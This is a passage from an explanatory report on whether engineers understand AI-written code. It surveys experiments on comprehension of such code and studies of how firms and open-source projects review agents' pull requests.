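Osmani argues that if the engineer wrote down all these decisions beforehand, in enough detail to fix everything the program does, the specification would be more or less the program, in a language that no computer can run. Tests help with decisions she has thought of, but nobody writes a test for a possibility that never occurred to them. Osmani gives the example of items on a screen that turn completely transparent while the user drags them.

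Compilers and agents also differ in what people keep. A Java programmer saves her Java, edits it and compiles it again, and she can throw the machine code away. Many engineers who use agents keep the generated code and lose the instructions, so the next change starts from code that contains the agent's decisions without the reasons for them.

How well the comparison holds therefore depends on how the engineer and the agent work. If the agent asks about the failed payment before it writes any code, and the engineer records her answer next to the code, she can predict the program's behaviour from a text she knows. If the agent guesses and she reads only its summary, she can't predict it that way. AI may have written 100% of the code in both cases.

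### An illustrative formula

The positions above differ over one quantity, and simple algebra shows its effect. Comprehension debt depends on whether anyone on the team understands a piece of code, so let *U* be the fraction of new code that at least one team member understands. *U* depends on the AI-written share, *s*, and on the fractions of human-written and AI-written new code that someone understands, *uₕ* and *uₐ*.

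As with average understanding, the share sets the weights:

*U* = (1 − *s*) × *uₕ* + *s* × *uₐ*.

Suppose *uₕ* is 0.9, since people sometimes paste in code or forget what they wrote. All the values are invented. The table compares a team that studies AI-written code carefully with one that mostly approves it without careful study.

| | AI writes 25% | AI writes 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Someone understands 80% of AI's code (*uₐ* = 0.8) | 0.875 | 0.825 |
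| Someone understands 30% of AI's code (*uₐ* = 0.3) | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Tripling the AI-written share lowers *U* by only five points for the careful team and by thirty for the careless team. But the largest difference in the table is within the right-hand column. If a team keeps its share at 75% while its reviewers go from careful to careless, *U* falls from 0.825 to 0.45.

A ten-point drop in *uₐ* lowers the team's *U* by 2.5 points when AI writes a quarter of the code and by 7.5 points when it writes three-quarters. A high share therefore indicates that the team's understanding depends heavily on its habits of reading and checking, but not what those habits are.

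The formula is a simplified illustration. It counts every line equally, although *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* notes that a single critical, opaque component can create a lot of debt. It also assumes that *uₕ* and *uₐ* do not depend on *s*, but in practice they might well. A team that gives agents the routine work first will hand over harder code as the share rises, which would lower *uₐ*. The people who still write a quarter of the code may understand even that part less well, because it relies on the three-quarters they did not write.

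Nobody has measured *uₕ* and *uₐ* for a working team, but experiments on short tasks have measured narrower things. In one by Oertel and colleagues, 35 participants found 11% more planted errors in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated with AI.

### Eight times as much code

A percentage also doesn't show the amount of code. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May. At that share, up to 1.6 times the 2024 amount per engineer is code that Anthropic does not attribute to Claude. People may therefore be writing as much as they did in 2024, or more, but someone now has to read Claude's code to understand it.

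These are rough numbers. The eightfold rise is for a typical engineer and the 80% is for the whole company, so multiplying them assumes the typical engineer uses Claude as much as the company does overall. Anthropic also gives two baselines for the rise, 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another. A line that Claude rewrites three times may count three times, although people need to understand only the last version. If Claude uses more lines than a person would for the same job, eight times as much code is less than eight times as much to understand.

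Reading all the code would be a problem even if the true rise were half as large. Suppose that one colleague reviews every change before it is merged, and that in 2024 each engineer spent half an hour a day reviewing one unit of code. In 2026 she would have eight units of her colleagues' code to review, plus the 6.4 units that Claude wrote for her. At the old speed, that would take more than seven hours a day, or over three and a half if both amounts were halved. Pacheco estimates that an engineer can really concentrate for three or four hours a day. Typing less saves her some time, but hardly that much, and Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck.

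Combining the volume with the formula shows how both camps could be right. The next table uses the invented fractions from before and assumes that AI wrote none of the code in 2024 and 80% of it in 2026.

| Units of code per engineer per day | 2024 | 2026, careful team | 2026, careless team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Someone understands | 0.9 | 6.56 | 3.36 |
| Nobody understands | 0.1 | 1.44 | 4.64 |

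Even the careless team understands almost four times as much new code as it did in 2024, which fits the optimists' view that engineers can now command far more software. But the careful team produces 14 times as much code that nobody understands as in 2024, and the careless team 46 times as much. To add no more such code per day than in 2024, engineers would have to understand all but one in eighty new lines.

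## Experiments on how well people understand AI-written code

In five experiments from 2026, people who had relied on AI understood less or learned less. The gap ranged from modest to very large, and much of the variation came from how people had worked with the AI.

### Questions about one's own program

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a small web game, a version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board with two symbols per turn. Half the students used an agent that edited their files and let them accept or reject the changes. The other half used a chatbot, also based on GPT-4.1, that could not see their code, helped only with the programming language, and gave at most five lines at a time. These students therefore had to write the program themselves or adapt generic snippets. Balepur and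 colleagues preferred this to a group with no AI because people in such groups often use AI secretly.

The students did not know that a test would follow. Once they had submitted their games, they answered twelve questions about their own code without being able to look at it. An AI model wrote the questions to fit each program, and they took four forms:

- pick out which functions and page elements from a list exist in the program;
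- choose which of two snippets that do the same thing is the one in the program;
- say what a given snippet is for;
- say how the page would behave if somebody changed a snippet in a certain way.

Agent users built more accurate games in less time than chatbot users but scored much lower on the questions. The gap in scores was more than 0.8 in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. At a *d* of 0.8, about 79% of the chatbot users would outscore the average agent user.

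Half of the questions test memory as much as understanding. A student can forget whether her program uses the name `drawBoard` or `renderBoard` and still know how it works. But agent users were also worse at saying what a snippet was for. They were not clearly worse at working out the effect of a change, although that question comes closest to testing whether someone can predict what code will do.

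Balepur and colleagues then had the students modify their games. Everyone had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button, using only the restrictive chatbot. Agent users did not do much better than chatbot users, although they started from better games. Among students whose first games were equally good, the agent users did worse. The agent had given them a sound program that they knew less well, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. At a company, changes could likewise go smoothly for a while because the code is good, even though the engineers know little about it.

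Before the task, the students took a quiz on web programming. Among chatbot users, those with higher quiz scores built better games. Among agent users, novices submitted games as accurate as the experts', so a reader can't tell from the code alone whether an expert or a novice submitted it. In both groups, though, the more skilled students understood their own code better.

### Finding and repairing faults

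Companies most need the kind of understanding that helps when software breaks. Oertel and colleagues at the University of Rostock tested this with 35 participants, a mix of students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant received three small Java tasks. They solved one by hand and one with a chat model (Qwen3-32B, running on the researchers' own equipment), and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted errors, such as a plus changed to a minus, in both solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third task that the participant had never seen. Participants were asked to find the errors in all three programs. Because everyone worked in all three ways, the results do not depend on one group having better programmers.

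| Code | Errors found | Time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Made with the chat model | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

(The times allow for differences in experience and between tasks.)

People knew the code they had made with AI almost as well as their own and far better than a stranger's. Prompting the AI, judging its answers and fitting them into the program evidently taught them something about the code. They gained 83% of the advantage of writing the code themselves when measured by time, and 61% when measured by errors found. These percentages are rough because the unseen programs contained five errors and the others four.

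The difference in time per error between handwritten and chat-made code was also only just statistically significant. If there were no real difference, an experiment like this would still produce one at least this large about 4% of the time.

Participants saved about ten minutes of programming by using the chat model, then spent half a minute longer looking for errors. Oertel and colleagues call the debt small and promptly repaid. That holds for time, but participants also missed 20% of the errors in the chat model's code, against 11.5% in their own. In a real product, those errors could take much more than ten minutes to deal with.

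A harder test produced a much larger gap. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, recruited 78 novices, mostly students, who knew some JavaScript but had never worked professionally with React, a widely used toolkit for web pages. They had 90 minutes to build an application for choosing courses. One group of 26 worked by hand. Another could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside the code editor Cursor, where one click inserted its code. Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI, planted a fault in everyone's program and gave them half an hour to repair it. The fault stopped the program from waiting for the database to confirm an enrolment, so a course could appear on the student's list and vanish when the page reloaded.

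Of the 26 people who had worked by hand, 18 repaired the fault. Only 6 of the 26 who had used AI freely did so, although their applications had passed 92% of the tests in the first part, compared with 65% for the handwritten ones.

The handwritten programs are an awkward baseline because most were unfinished when time ran out. The people who wrote them had also spent 88 minutes on the code, compared with 48 minutes for those with AI, so they had more practice with React just before the test. But that practice is part of what people lose when AI writes the code.

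### Learning something new

Engineers also need to know the components that their code relies on, or they can't judge what an AI does with them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, to 52 programmers who had never used it. Most were professional or freelance developers. Half could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

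According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI users averaged 50% on the quiz and the other participants averaged 67%. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect size was *d* = 0.74. The result is unfavorable to Anthropic, which makes its own coding agent. The AI users were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant.

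The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think errors explain this. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out each one, while the typical AI user ran into one. Five of the Rostock participants similarly said that their own earlier mistakes had helped them guess where the planted errors would be.

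Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested whether such a gap lasts. They had 55 undergraduates, in or just past their first programming course, solve three problems in C using either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features turned off. The ChatGPT users scored 89% on their code and the others 69%. But on ten questions about the problems and their solutions, the ChatGPT users scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%, so the gap had barely changed.

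For one of the ten questions, the students had to write down any line of the code they had submitted. Right after the session, 85% of the students without AI did this accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT users. Two days later, 41% of the ChatGPT users could not recall even part of a line, compared with 4% of the others.

The ChatGPT users may have learned less partly because they spent less time on the problems, 16 minutes compared with 24 for the others. Time can't be the whole explanation, because Shen and Tamkin found a gap of about the same size between groups that worked for nearly the same length of time.

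### How large is the gap?

| Experiment | Participants | Measure of understanding | With AI | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | questions on their own code | agent: lower by more than 0.8 in *d* | restrictive chatbot |
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 students, academics and developers | planted errors found | chat model: 80% | by hand: 88.5% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | quiz on a new library | chat assistant: 50% | no AI: 67% |
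| Bergh and colleagues | 55 first-year students | questions straight after the task | ChatGPT: 41% | web search: 53% |
| Sankaranarayanan | 78 novices | people who repaired a fault | one-click insertion: 23% | by hand: 69% |

These percentages can't be averaged because some are shares of a quiz and others are shares of a group of people. They are the closest anyone has come to measuring *h* − *a*, the comprehension gap in the formula for a team's average understanding. The measured gaps vary widely in size but all have the same direction, which supports a weak version of the authorship inference, that people who write code themselves understand it better on average.

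Some other experiments found no gap in understanding between work done with and without AI. Oertel and colleagues mention two of them. In *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* (2025), 15 people extended a program that others had written. GitHub Copilot improved their performance but not their comprehension. In an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues with 21 people, comprehension was about the same with and without AI. Bergh and colleagues describe an older study of beginners learning Python, in which AI help made no significant difference to what they remembered immediately or a week later. An experiment with 15 or 21 people can easily miss a moderate gap. Still, AI help does not seem to reduce understanding every time.

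### Same share, different understanding

The results from Sankaranarayanan's third group, of 26 people, are the most relevant to whether the AI-written share can indicate understanding. This group used the same AI, but a plug-in blocked the AI's code until participants had explained in their own words how it worked. Another AI model, GPT-4o, graded each explanation from 1 to 5 and let the code through at 3 or above. A participant who wrote only that clicking the button added the course to the list would get a 1. To get a 3, a participant had to explain, for example, that the program waits for the database before it updates the list, so that the two always match. Participants needed 2.4 attempts on average.

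The participants who had to explain the AI's code built applications that passed 89% of the tests, working about as well as those of the people who used AI freely. But 16 of the 26 who had to explain the code could repair the fault, compared with 6 of the 26 who used AI freely. Sankaranarayanan doesn't say what share of the code AI wrote, but both groups had the same tool and met all the requirements, so the shares were probably similar. Explaining the code added about 16 minutes to the work, but they still finished 24 minutes sooner than the people who worked by hand.

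With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 63 percentage points. The design also has a flaw. The plug-in always asked how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the information the program is holding, such as the list of chosen courses. The planted fault was in that part of the program, so the explanations had partly prepared people for the test. The benefit might have been smaller if he had planted the fault elsewhere, such as in the check for overlapping timetables.

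Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants who used AI and found six patterns in how they worked. Quiz scores differed more between these patterns than between the groups with and without AI.

| How people used the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
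| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

Ranking these people by the share of their code that AI wrote would not put them in the order of their scores. The two who scored 86% and the four who scored 39% all had the assistant write their code, so their AI-written shares were probably close to 100%. The seven who asked only about concepts had a share near zero and scored about the same as the people who had no AI. The lowest scorers repeatedly asked the assistant to check and fix their code, and they may well have typed a good part of it themselves. The groups are tiny, though, and the two people could have scored 86% for many reasons.

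Nine people pasted the assistant's code and nine others retyped it by hand. Retyping took longer, but the two groups did about equally well on the quiz. A formula that counts keystrokes would credit the retyped code to the people who typed it, although they learned no more from it than those who pasted.

For each person, Oertel and colleagues measured the percentage of lines in the finished program that also appeared in the chat model's answers, which is very close to an AI-written share. People with a higher share took longer to find each planted error, so the share was somewhat informative about understanding. People who had copied more of the task description into their prompts, instead of putting the problem in their own words, were also slower, and the effect of a high share was much stronger among those who copied a lot. Oertel and colleagues had not planned this analysis and ran it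 on only 35 people, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, a high share matters most when people don't think about what they are asking for.

Balepur and colleagues looked for similar habits among their agent users. Nearly all of them, 25 out of 27, at some point pasted the game's requirements into a prompt, and their average score on the questions about their code was 65%. Nine students translated requirements into programming terms, for example by naming the kind of page element they wanted, and averaged 74%. The way students accepted changes mattered too. Six sometimes let the agent's edits through simply by sending their next prompt, and they averaged 62%. Seven accepted edits file by file and averaged 78%. (Many students appear in several of these groups because they worked in different ways at different times.)

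Six students asked the agent to explain the project to them, but they averaged only 64%. Students who accepted edits file by file scored higher than those who accepted them without careful review, but still below the average of the chatbot users, who had written most of their code themselves.

Habits and skill are also hard to separate. The students who accepted edits file by file had scored 71% on the web programming quiz before the task, while those who let edits through unseen had scored 60%. Careful people may simply be better programmers. The same doubt applies to the six people in Sankaranarayanan's experiment who used AI freely and still repaired the fault. They asked the AI for an explanation about four times each, while those who failed hardly asked at all. But he assigned the plug-in at random, so prior skill is unlikely to explain its effect. Requiring people to explain code seems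 to help them understand it better, at least when the test covers the same part of the program.

### How often people look at the code

These results make it important to know how often people read AI-written code when nothing forces them to. Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *The Vibe Paradox*, recorded the screens of 11 students who each worked for 20 minutes with GitHub Copilot's chat and 20 minutes with Cursor's agent. In one session they worked on a project of their own, and in the other on an unfamiliar program. Schutz and colleagues divided each session into cycles, from one prompt to the next, and noted what the students looked at during each cycle.

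With the chat tool, students read code in 62% of the cycles on the unfamiliar program and 73% on their own project. With the agent, they read it in 34% and 29%, respectively. They mostly ran the program instead to check whether it did what they had asked. In the most common cycle with the agent, students went straight from the prompt to running the program, without looking at the code or the agent's reply.

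The figures understate how much code the students saw, because Schutz and colleagues counted the agent's display of changed lines as part of its reply, not as code. Part of the difference also comes from how the tools work. Students using the chat tool had to open the right file to add its suggestion, while the agent edited the file for them. Many students who read code with the chat tool were perhaps only looking for the right place to make a change.

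Schutz and colleagues also estimated the students' mental effort, using a headset that measured electrical activity in the brain. The estimates were higher with the agent, so having it write the code had apparently not freed the students' attention for understanding that code. Such headsets give noisy signals, and one of the four combinations of tool and project had usable recordings from only three people. Schutz and colleagues did not test comprehension, so they don't know how much the students who skipped the code failed to understand.

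People often know that they have understood less. In Balepur and colleagues' study, agent users rated their understanding lower than chatbot users did but still preferred the agent. One student asked "What's the point of learning all this", since AI could build it. In the Rostock study, people who rated their understanding of a program higher found errors in it faster. A team could therefore learn something about its comprehension debt by asking its members how well they understand the code, which takes less effort than testing them and is more informative than counting the lines AI wrote.

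### What the experiments leave open

Every program in these experiments was small. Oertel and colleagues asked for a single method each time. The largest task, the course application, took the two groups with AI 48 and 65 minutes on average. Understanding a large product means knowing how hundreds of parts affect one another, so the gap in understanding might be different there. Three of the Rostock participants saw little or no difference in understanding on tasks this small but expected the difference to grow with the size of the task. The experiments also tested people one at a time, so they can't show whether somebody else on a team would have understood the code.

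Most participants were students. Shen and Tamkin's were working programmers, but they received a flat fee, had instructions to finish as fast as possible, and had no further use for Trio. An engineer who is on call for the software has a better reason to study it. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who relied on a device to store information did worse on a later memory test. The loss almost disappeared when people knew that the test was coming. The programmers in Rostock and the students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment did not know they would be tested, so the results may exaggerate the gap among people who expect to be responsible for the code and have time to study it.

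The AI tools in the five comparisons relied on models from 2024 and 2025, which were much weaker than those engineers now use. It is unclear whether stronger models would help or hurt understanding. When the Rostock researchers tested their model, it failed one of the three tasks on every first attempt, so people had to find out what was wrong and learned from that. With a model that made no mistakes, they would not have had that reason to examine the code. Oertel and colleagues also suggest that a better model could write code closer to what people expect, which would make it easier to follow. The students in Schutz and colleagues' experiment had access to newer models, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent's default, but that experiment did not test understanding.

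All the tests came within hours or, at most, two days. Over years, people might lose the skill to understand code at all, or learn faster because AI explains so much to them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Yao argues that a programmer who uses AI instead of practising and one who uses it to practise better can produce the same AI-assisted work but differ in skill. To test this, Yao looked at which users later qualified for two international contests that supervise entrants in person and forbid AI. The patterns fit the idea that these contests favour people who add AI to their practice over those who replace practice with it. However, Codeforces does not police the use of AI, so Yao had to infer from practice records how people used it.

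## How AI-written changes are reviewed and edited at work

At work, engineers do much of their reading of new code during review, before it is merged. Executives rely on this step when they say engineers have approved the AI's code. In the experiments on small programs, people who accepted an agent's changes file by file knew their programs better than people who accepted changes without looking at them. Companies and open-source projects keep records of their reviews, so researchers can check how much reviewing they do.

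### What approval involves

On GitHub, where many companies and open-source projects keep their code, a reviewer approves a change by choosing "Approve" and submitting a form. GitHub stores her name, the time and any comments, but not how closely she read the code.

Companies set their own rules about who may approve code changes. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), combines a large statistical study with interviews. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the study, a junior engineer told them that only one senior colleague could approve changes on the project, and that this colleague got to the junior's work about once a week. Someone who has to approve a week's worth of changes in one sitting has a reason to read quickly.

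AI also does some of the reviewing. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub as saying that an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on its site. In those reviews, the agent may have left a few remarks for a person to consider, or no person may have looked at the change. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, people still did most of the reviewing. Nearly 80% of the firms had used AI review tools by March 2026, but the tools wrote only 23.3% of the review comments and appeared on 10.8% of pull requests.

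AAIF's *Code Is Cheap, Proof Is the Bottleneck* describes a software platform at A Place for Mom, an American company that helps families find care for elderly relatives. Agents have written the platform's code from the start, and ten stages of AI review check each change. In ten months the team merged 2,822 of its 3,478 pull requests, or about nine a day. A person who approves a change after this process can rely on the agents' reports instead of reading the code.

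Teams do this partly because so much work is waiting for approval. Epoch AI looked at 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository and had AI models estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, a contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure on 8% of days worked, up from 1% in the last quarter of 2025. The estimates are rough, and Epoch AI treats them as an upper limit on the time saved. Reading code is usually faster than writing it, but a colleague who studies the output of such a day will have little time left for her own work.

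### Reviews at 700 firms

Chen and Stratton got their data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' activity. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million work events, such as code changes, completed tasks and calendar entries, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that adopted agents at different times to separate the effect of agents from other changes over the same period. Suppose reviews take 20 hours on average at two firms in February. Firm A adopts agents in March and firm B in December. By November, reviews take 30 hours at A and 22 at B. Something other than agents has added two hours at B and would presumably have done the same at A, so Chen and Stratton would attribute eight of A's ten extra hours to agents.

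The design works only if the two firms would have changed in the same way without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the date of adoption depends on how long a firm takes to complete security checks, legal approval and trials, which has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. The results would be misleading if firms tended to rewrite their review rules in the same month they bought agents.

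In November 2026, Chen and Stratton updated the paper with data up to August. The new version covers 445 million events at 655 firms, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

| Change after a firm adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time per pull request | +49% | +56.1% |
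| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Finished tasks | no significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |

In the August version, the share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes rose from 13% to about 25%. The average size of a pull request did not change significantly, so larger pull requests can't explain the extra comments and corrections.

Agents increased firms' finished work much less than they increased the amount of code. The August estimates were compatible with no gain in finished tasks and ruled out a gain of more than 12%. The November estimate is slightly above that limit, perhaps because it includes five more months with better agents. Public projects show the same pattern. Agents raised the number of commits by 240%, projects by 80% and releases by only 30%, according to Pipeline Mag's account of *Writing vs shipping code*, a paper by Demirer, Musolff and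 Yang. The paper attributes the gap to human bottlenecks between writing code and releasing software. If people were approving everything without careful review, more of the extra code should have become finished work, although a shortage of good ideas could also explain the gap.

### What a slow review means

Woodruff wrote that review becomes a rubber stamp in most teams using AI. After reading the November version the next day, he withdrew the claim and concluded that the typical firm responds to agents "by reading harder". He still suspects that firms that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

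His new conclusion may go too far in the other direction. Woodruff also reports that firms put 43.4% more labour into review and 22.7% less into coding, while lines of code rose by 44%. If these estimates describe the same workforce, reviewers spent about as much effort on each line as before, and only 6% more on each pull request. That is still a good result for the optimists, because reviewers kept up with a large increase in code, but it does not show that they read any line more closely.

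The longer review times mostly measure things other than time spent reading code. Each pull request waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer. Active review took 58.5% longer, but this may include hours when the author was correcting the code and the reviewer was in meetings. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, which studies public pull requests, also measures the total time from opening a pull request to closing it, including nights and weekends.

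Even an exact count of reading minutes would be an ambiguous measure of understanding. A reviewer may take an hour because she is checking every branch of the program, or because she can't follow it. In the second case, she may approve the change because she has run out of questions. Another reviewer may approve in two minutes because he designed the change with the author that morning and knows what to look for. A third may approve just as quickly because he trusts the tests.

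The near-doubling in requests for changes is better evidence, because a person has to notice something before objecting to it. Pipeline Mag takes the increase to mean that agents' drafts are worse than human ones. Firms may also have become stricter. The same junior engineer described a new rule requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code. Such a rule would produce more objections even if the code were as good as before, and it would make people read more of it.

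Woodruff also reports that 82.8% of reviews came from someone already familiar with the code. This supports the idea that reviewers understand what they approve, though a data set of work events can probably identify familiarity only from past activity, such as earlier changes to the same files, which again means inferring understanding from authorship. The finding also suggests a limit on how much a firm can review. If people became familiar with the code mainly by writing it, a firm whose agents write most new code will gradually have fewer people who know each part, unless reviewing teaches them as much as writing did.

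Companies also have a strong financial reason to shorten reviews. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output would rise 57.8% by 2031 if reviewing continued at its present speed, and 341.4% if it sped up as much as coding. Woodruff worries that managers will pursue the larger increase by letting AI approve more changes or by setting targets for merge times. Better tests and smaller changes would also shorten merge times, and a manager's dashboard would show the same improvement either way.

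### Changes that no person reviewed

Data from public repositories is less reassuring than data from Jellyfish's customers. *On Autopilot?* (2026) compared merged pull requests that people made with AI help to those they made alone. It also grouped contributors by code ownership, which is roughly how much of the existing code was their work. The shares of merged pull requests that received no human feedback, calculated from the paper's counts, are shown below with the average time to close them.

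| Contributor's ownership of the code | Made with AI help | Made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half | 61% (1.03 days) | 15% (2.32 days) |
| Lower half | 58% (0.62 days) | 23% (1.82 days) |
| None | 87% (0.18 days) | 23% (3.68 days) |

Of the merged changes made with AI help, 79% received no feedback from a person, compared with 20% of other merged changes. People who owned none of the code got the least feedback on their AI-assisted changes, which were merged in about four hours on average. They are also the least likely to notice when AI-written code relies on a wrong assumption about how the rest of the program works.

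When an AI opened pull requests by itself, however, the project's contributors commented on or reviewed all but 1.3% of them. Perhaps they assume that a person who submits AI-written code has already checked it, and so give more attention to code that no person submitted. Missing comments show only that nobody else left a record of reading a change, and the person who submitted it may have read every line.

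Other studies also found that people leave no review on most agents' pull requests, but they differ on whether AI is the reason. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, slightly more than for people's, but 58% of those reviews involved only AI. These figures imply that a person reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and at most a third of the human ones. Because people reviewed few pull requests of either kind in these projects, the AI-written share of the code would be almost no help in estimating how much of it a second person had read.

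*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found a much larger difference among projects that merge some changes without review. These projects skipped review for 8% to 14% of human pull requests, depending on the kind of change, but for 69% of agents' pull requests that changed tests, 41% of those that restructured code and 25% of those that fixed bugs. This looks like a deliberate choice to spend time where a mistake would matter most. Merging test changes unreviewed carries some risk, because a team that relies on its tests when approving other code needs them to be right. The share of repositories that merge every agent pull request unreviewed fell steadily during the period studied.

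Reviewers also use comments differently when an agent wrote the code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, about 26% of the comments people left on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people. An instruction like "rename this and add a test for empty orders" shows that the reviewer read at least part of the change, but a reviewer could write "fix the failing tests" after reading only the test results.

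#### Speed and size

The fastest merges come from agents that run on a company's servers instead of the programmer's computer. Amplifying's *OpenAI Codex* reports that people merged 87.5% of the pull requests from the cloud version of OpenAI's agent in the summer of 2026. In a sample of 120 merged pull requests, the median time to merge was 20 minutes overall, eight minutes for those that no person reviewed, and about four hours for the rest. Eight minutes is long enough to read a 20-line change properly, but hardly long enough for a 1,000-line one.

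Only 20% of the merged pull requests that Amplifying sampled had a human review. The share was 32% in repositories that belonged to a company or had at least ten stars (GitHub's version of likes). In a far larger count, only 2.9% had any record of a review, even by a bot. The difference suggests that the sample contained a larger share of serious projects. Many of the less serious projects are probably personal ones with nobody else to review the code, and some will never have users whom a mistake could harm.

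Studies that compare agents more broadly find smaller differences in speed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's in every quarter of development, but the overall difference was too small to matter in practice. The paper suggests that developers may merge agents' work faster because they have become used to judging it. But merge times for agents' pull requests barely changed from one quarter to the next, which counts against that explanation.

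It also found hardly any difference in size between agents' and people's pull requests, in line with Chen and Stratton's result. In mid-2026, however, DX's survey of its customers found that pull requests had nearly doubled in size. If changes get larger, reviewers may well reject more of them. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which summarises earlier research, reports that projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's and that larger ones do worse, whichever agent wrote them.

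A rejection does not prove that someone read the code. In one study, the main reasons for rejection included duplicates, failed tests and reviewers abandoning the pull request. In another, most rejected pull requests were closed without a comment on any line of code.

#### What vendors report

Companies that sell tools to engineering managers publish larger figures. Faros, which sells analytics software, followed 22,000 developers and reported that median review time rose by 441% under high AI adoption, according to NetForemost's *The Bottleneck Didn't Disappear, It Just Changed Its Address*. That is about eight times the increase Chen and Stratton found. Faros benefits commercially from reports of large hidden problems, because it earns money when managers decide that they can't see what is happening in their teams.

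Faros also reported that 31% more pull requests were merged with no human review. The 31% is the increase in unreviewed merges, not their share of all pull requests. A team that merged 31% more pull requests and reviewed the same proportion as before would see the same increase.

A third figure, an 861% increase in code churn, is the hardest to interpret because it counts repairs and redesigns alike. Churn usually means code that people delete or rewrite, often soon after writing it. An engineer might replace an agent's function because it lost customers' orders, or because she has thought of a cleaner design now that a second attempt takes five minutes. Replacing code for the second reason may even require her to understand it well.

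### What people do with code they accept

Editing AI-written code might be better evidence that a developer has read it than approving it, because editing takes more than a click. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* tracked what 1,141 developers did to AI completions after accepting them. An extension for a popular code editor saved a copy of the file whenever the programmer paused for a second, which produced 53,614 pairs of code before and after an edit.

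Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes. For 21% of the completions, the first edit was to remove them. When developers first tried to adapt a completion by changing a name or a value, they removed it in the next step 23% of the time. Most completions ended up either almost intact or completely gone, and in 36% of cases developers had added less than 5% of the final code. The researchers conclude that people expect AI's code to be usable almost immediately and put little effort into adapting it.

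Fifty-six percent of the edits changed what the code did, for example by adding a new calculation. Another 14% improved the code's quality, 10% adjusted details such as names, and 9% removed the completion.

Some kinds of edit are better evidence than others that a programmer has read the code. Suppose a completion works out a shop's delivery charge, and the programmer changes it so that orders over 50 euros are delivered free. She must have understood at least where the charge is set. She could rename the variable `cost` to `charge` after recognising only a word. If she deletes the completion, she may have carefully worked out that it would charge some customers twice, or she may have reacted quickly to code that looked too long. Leaving it unchanged is the least informative response, because programmers do this both when they have checked the code and found it right and when they have never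 looked at it.

The data probably miss many completions that programmers left unedited, because the researchers started with files that seemed to contain edits. AI also generated some of the recorded edits, and a programmer can accept a second suggestion that changes the first without studying either.

This study covers only completions. For agents, it cites work by Baumann and colleagues on 18,000 sessions, in which people kept 44% of the agents' code. In 41% of the sessions, people were "vibe coding", or leaving the writing to the agent. The other 56% of the code may have been dropped because a person disliked it or because the agent replaced it while revising its own work. The study also cites research by Nam and colleagues in which about 1,000 Google developers described changes in ordinary language and had an AI assistant make them. The developers then edited the code by hand 62% of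 the time and asked the assistant to try again 12% of the time. This behavior is closer to the habits that went with good understanding in the laboratory, but an assistant that makes one requested change at a time gives people more chances to step in than an agent that returns a finished pull request.

### Faults in merged code

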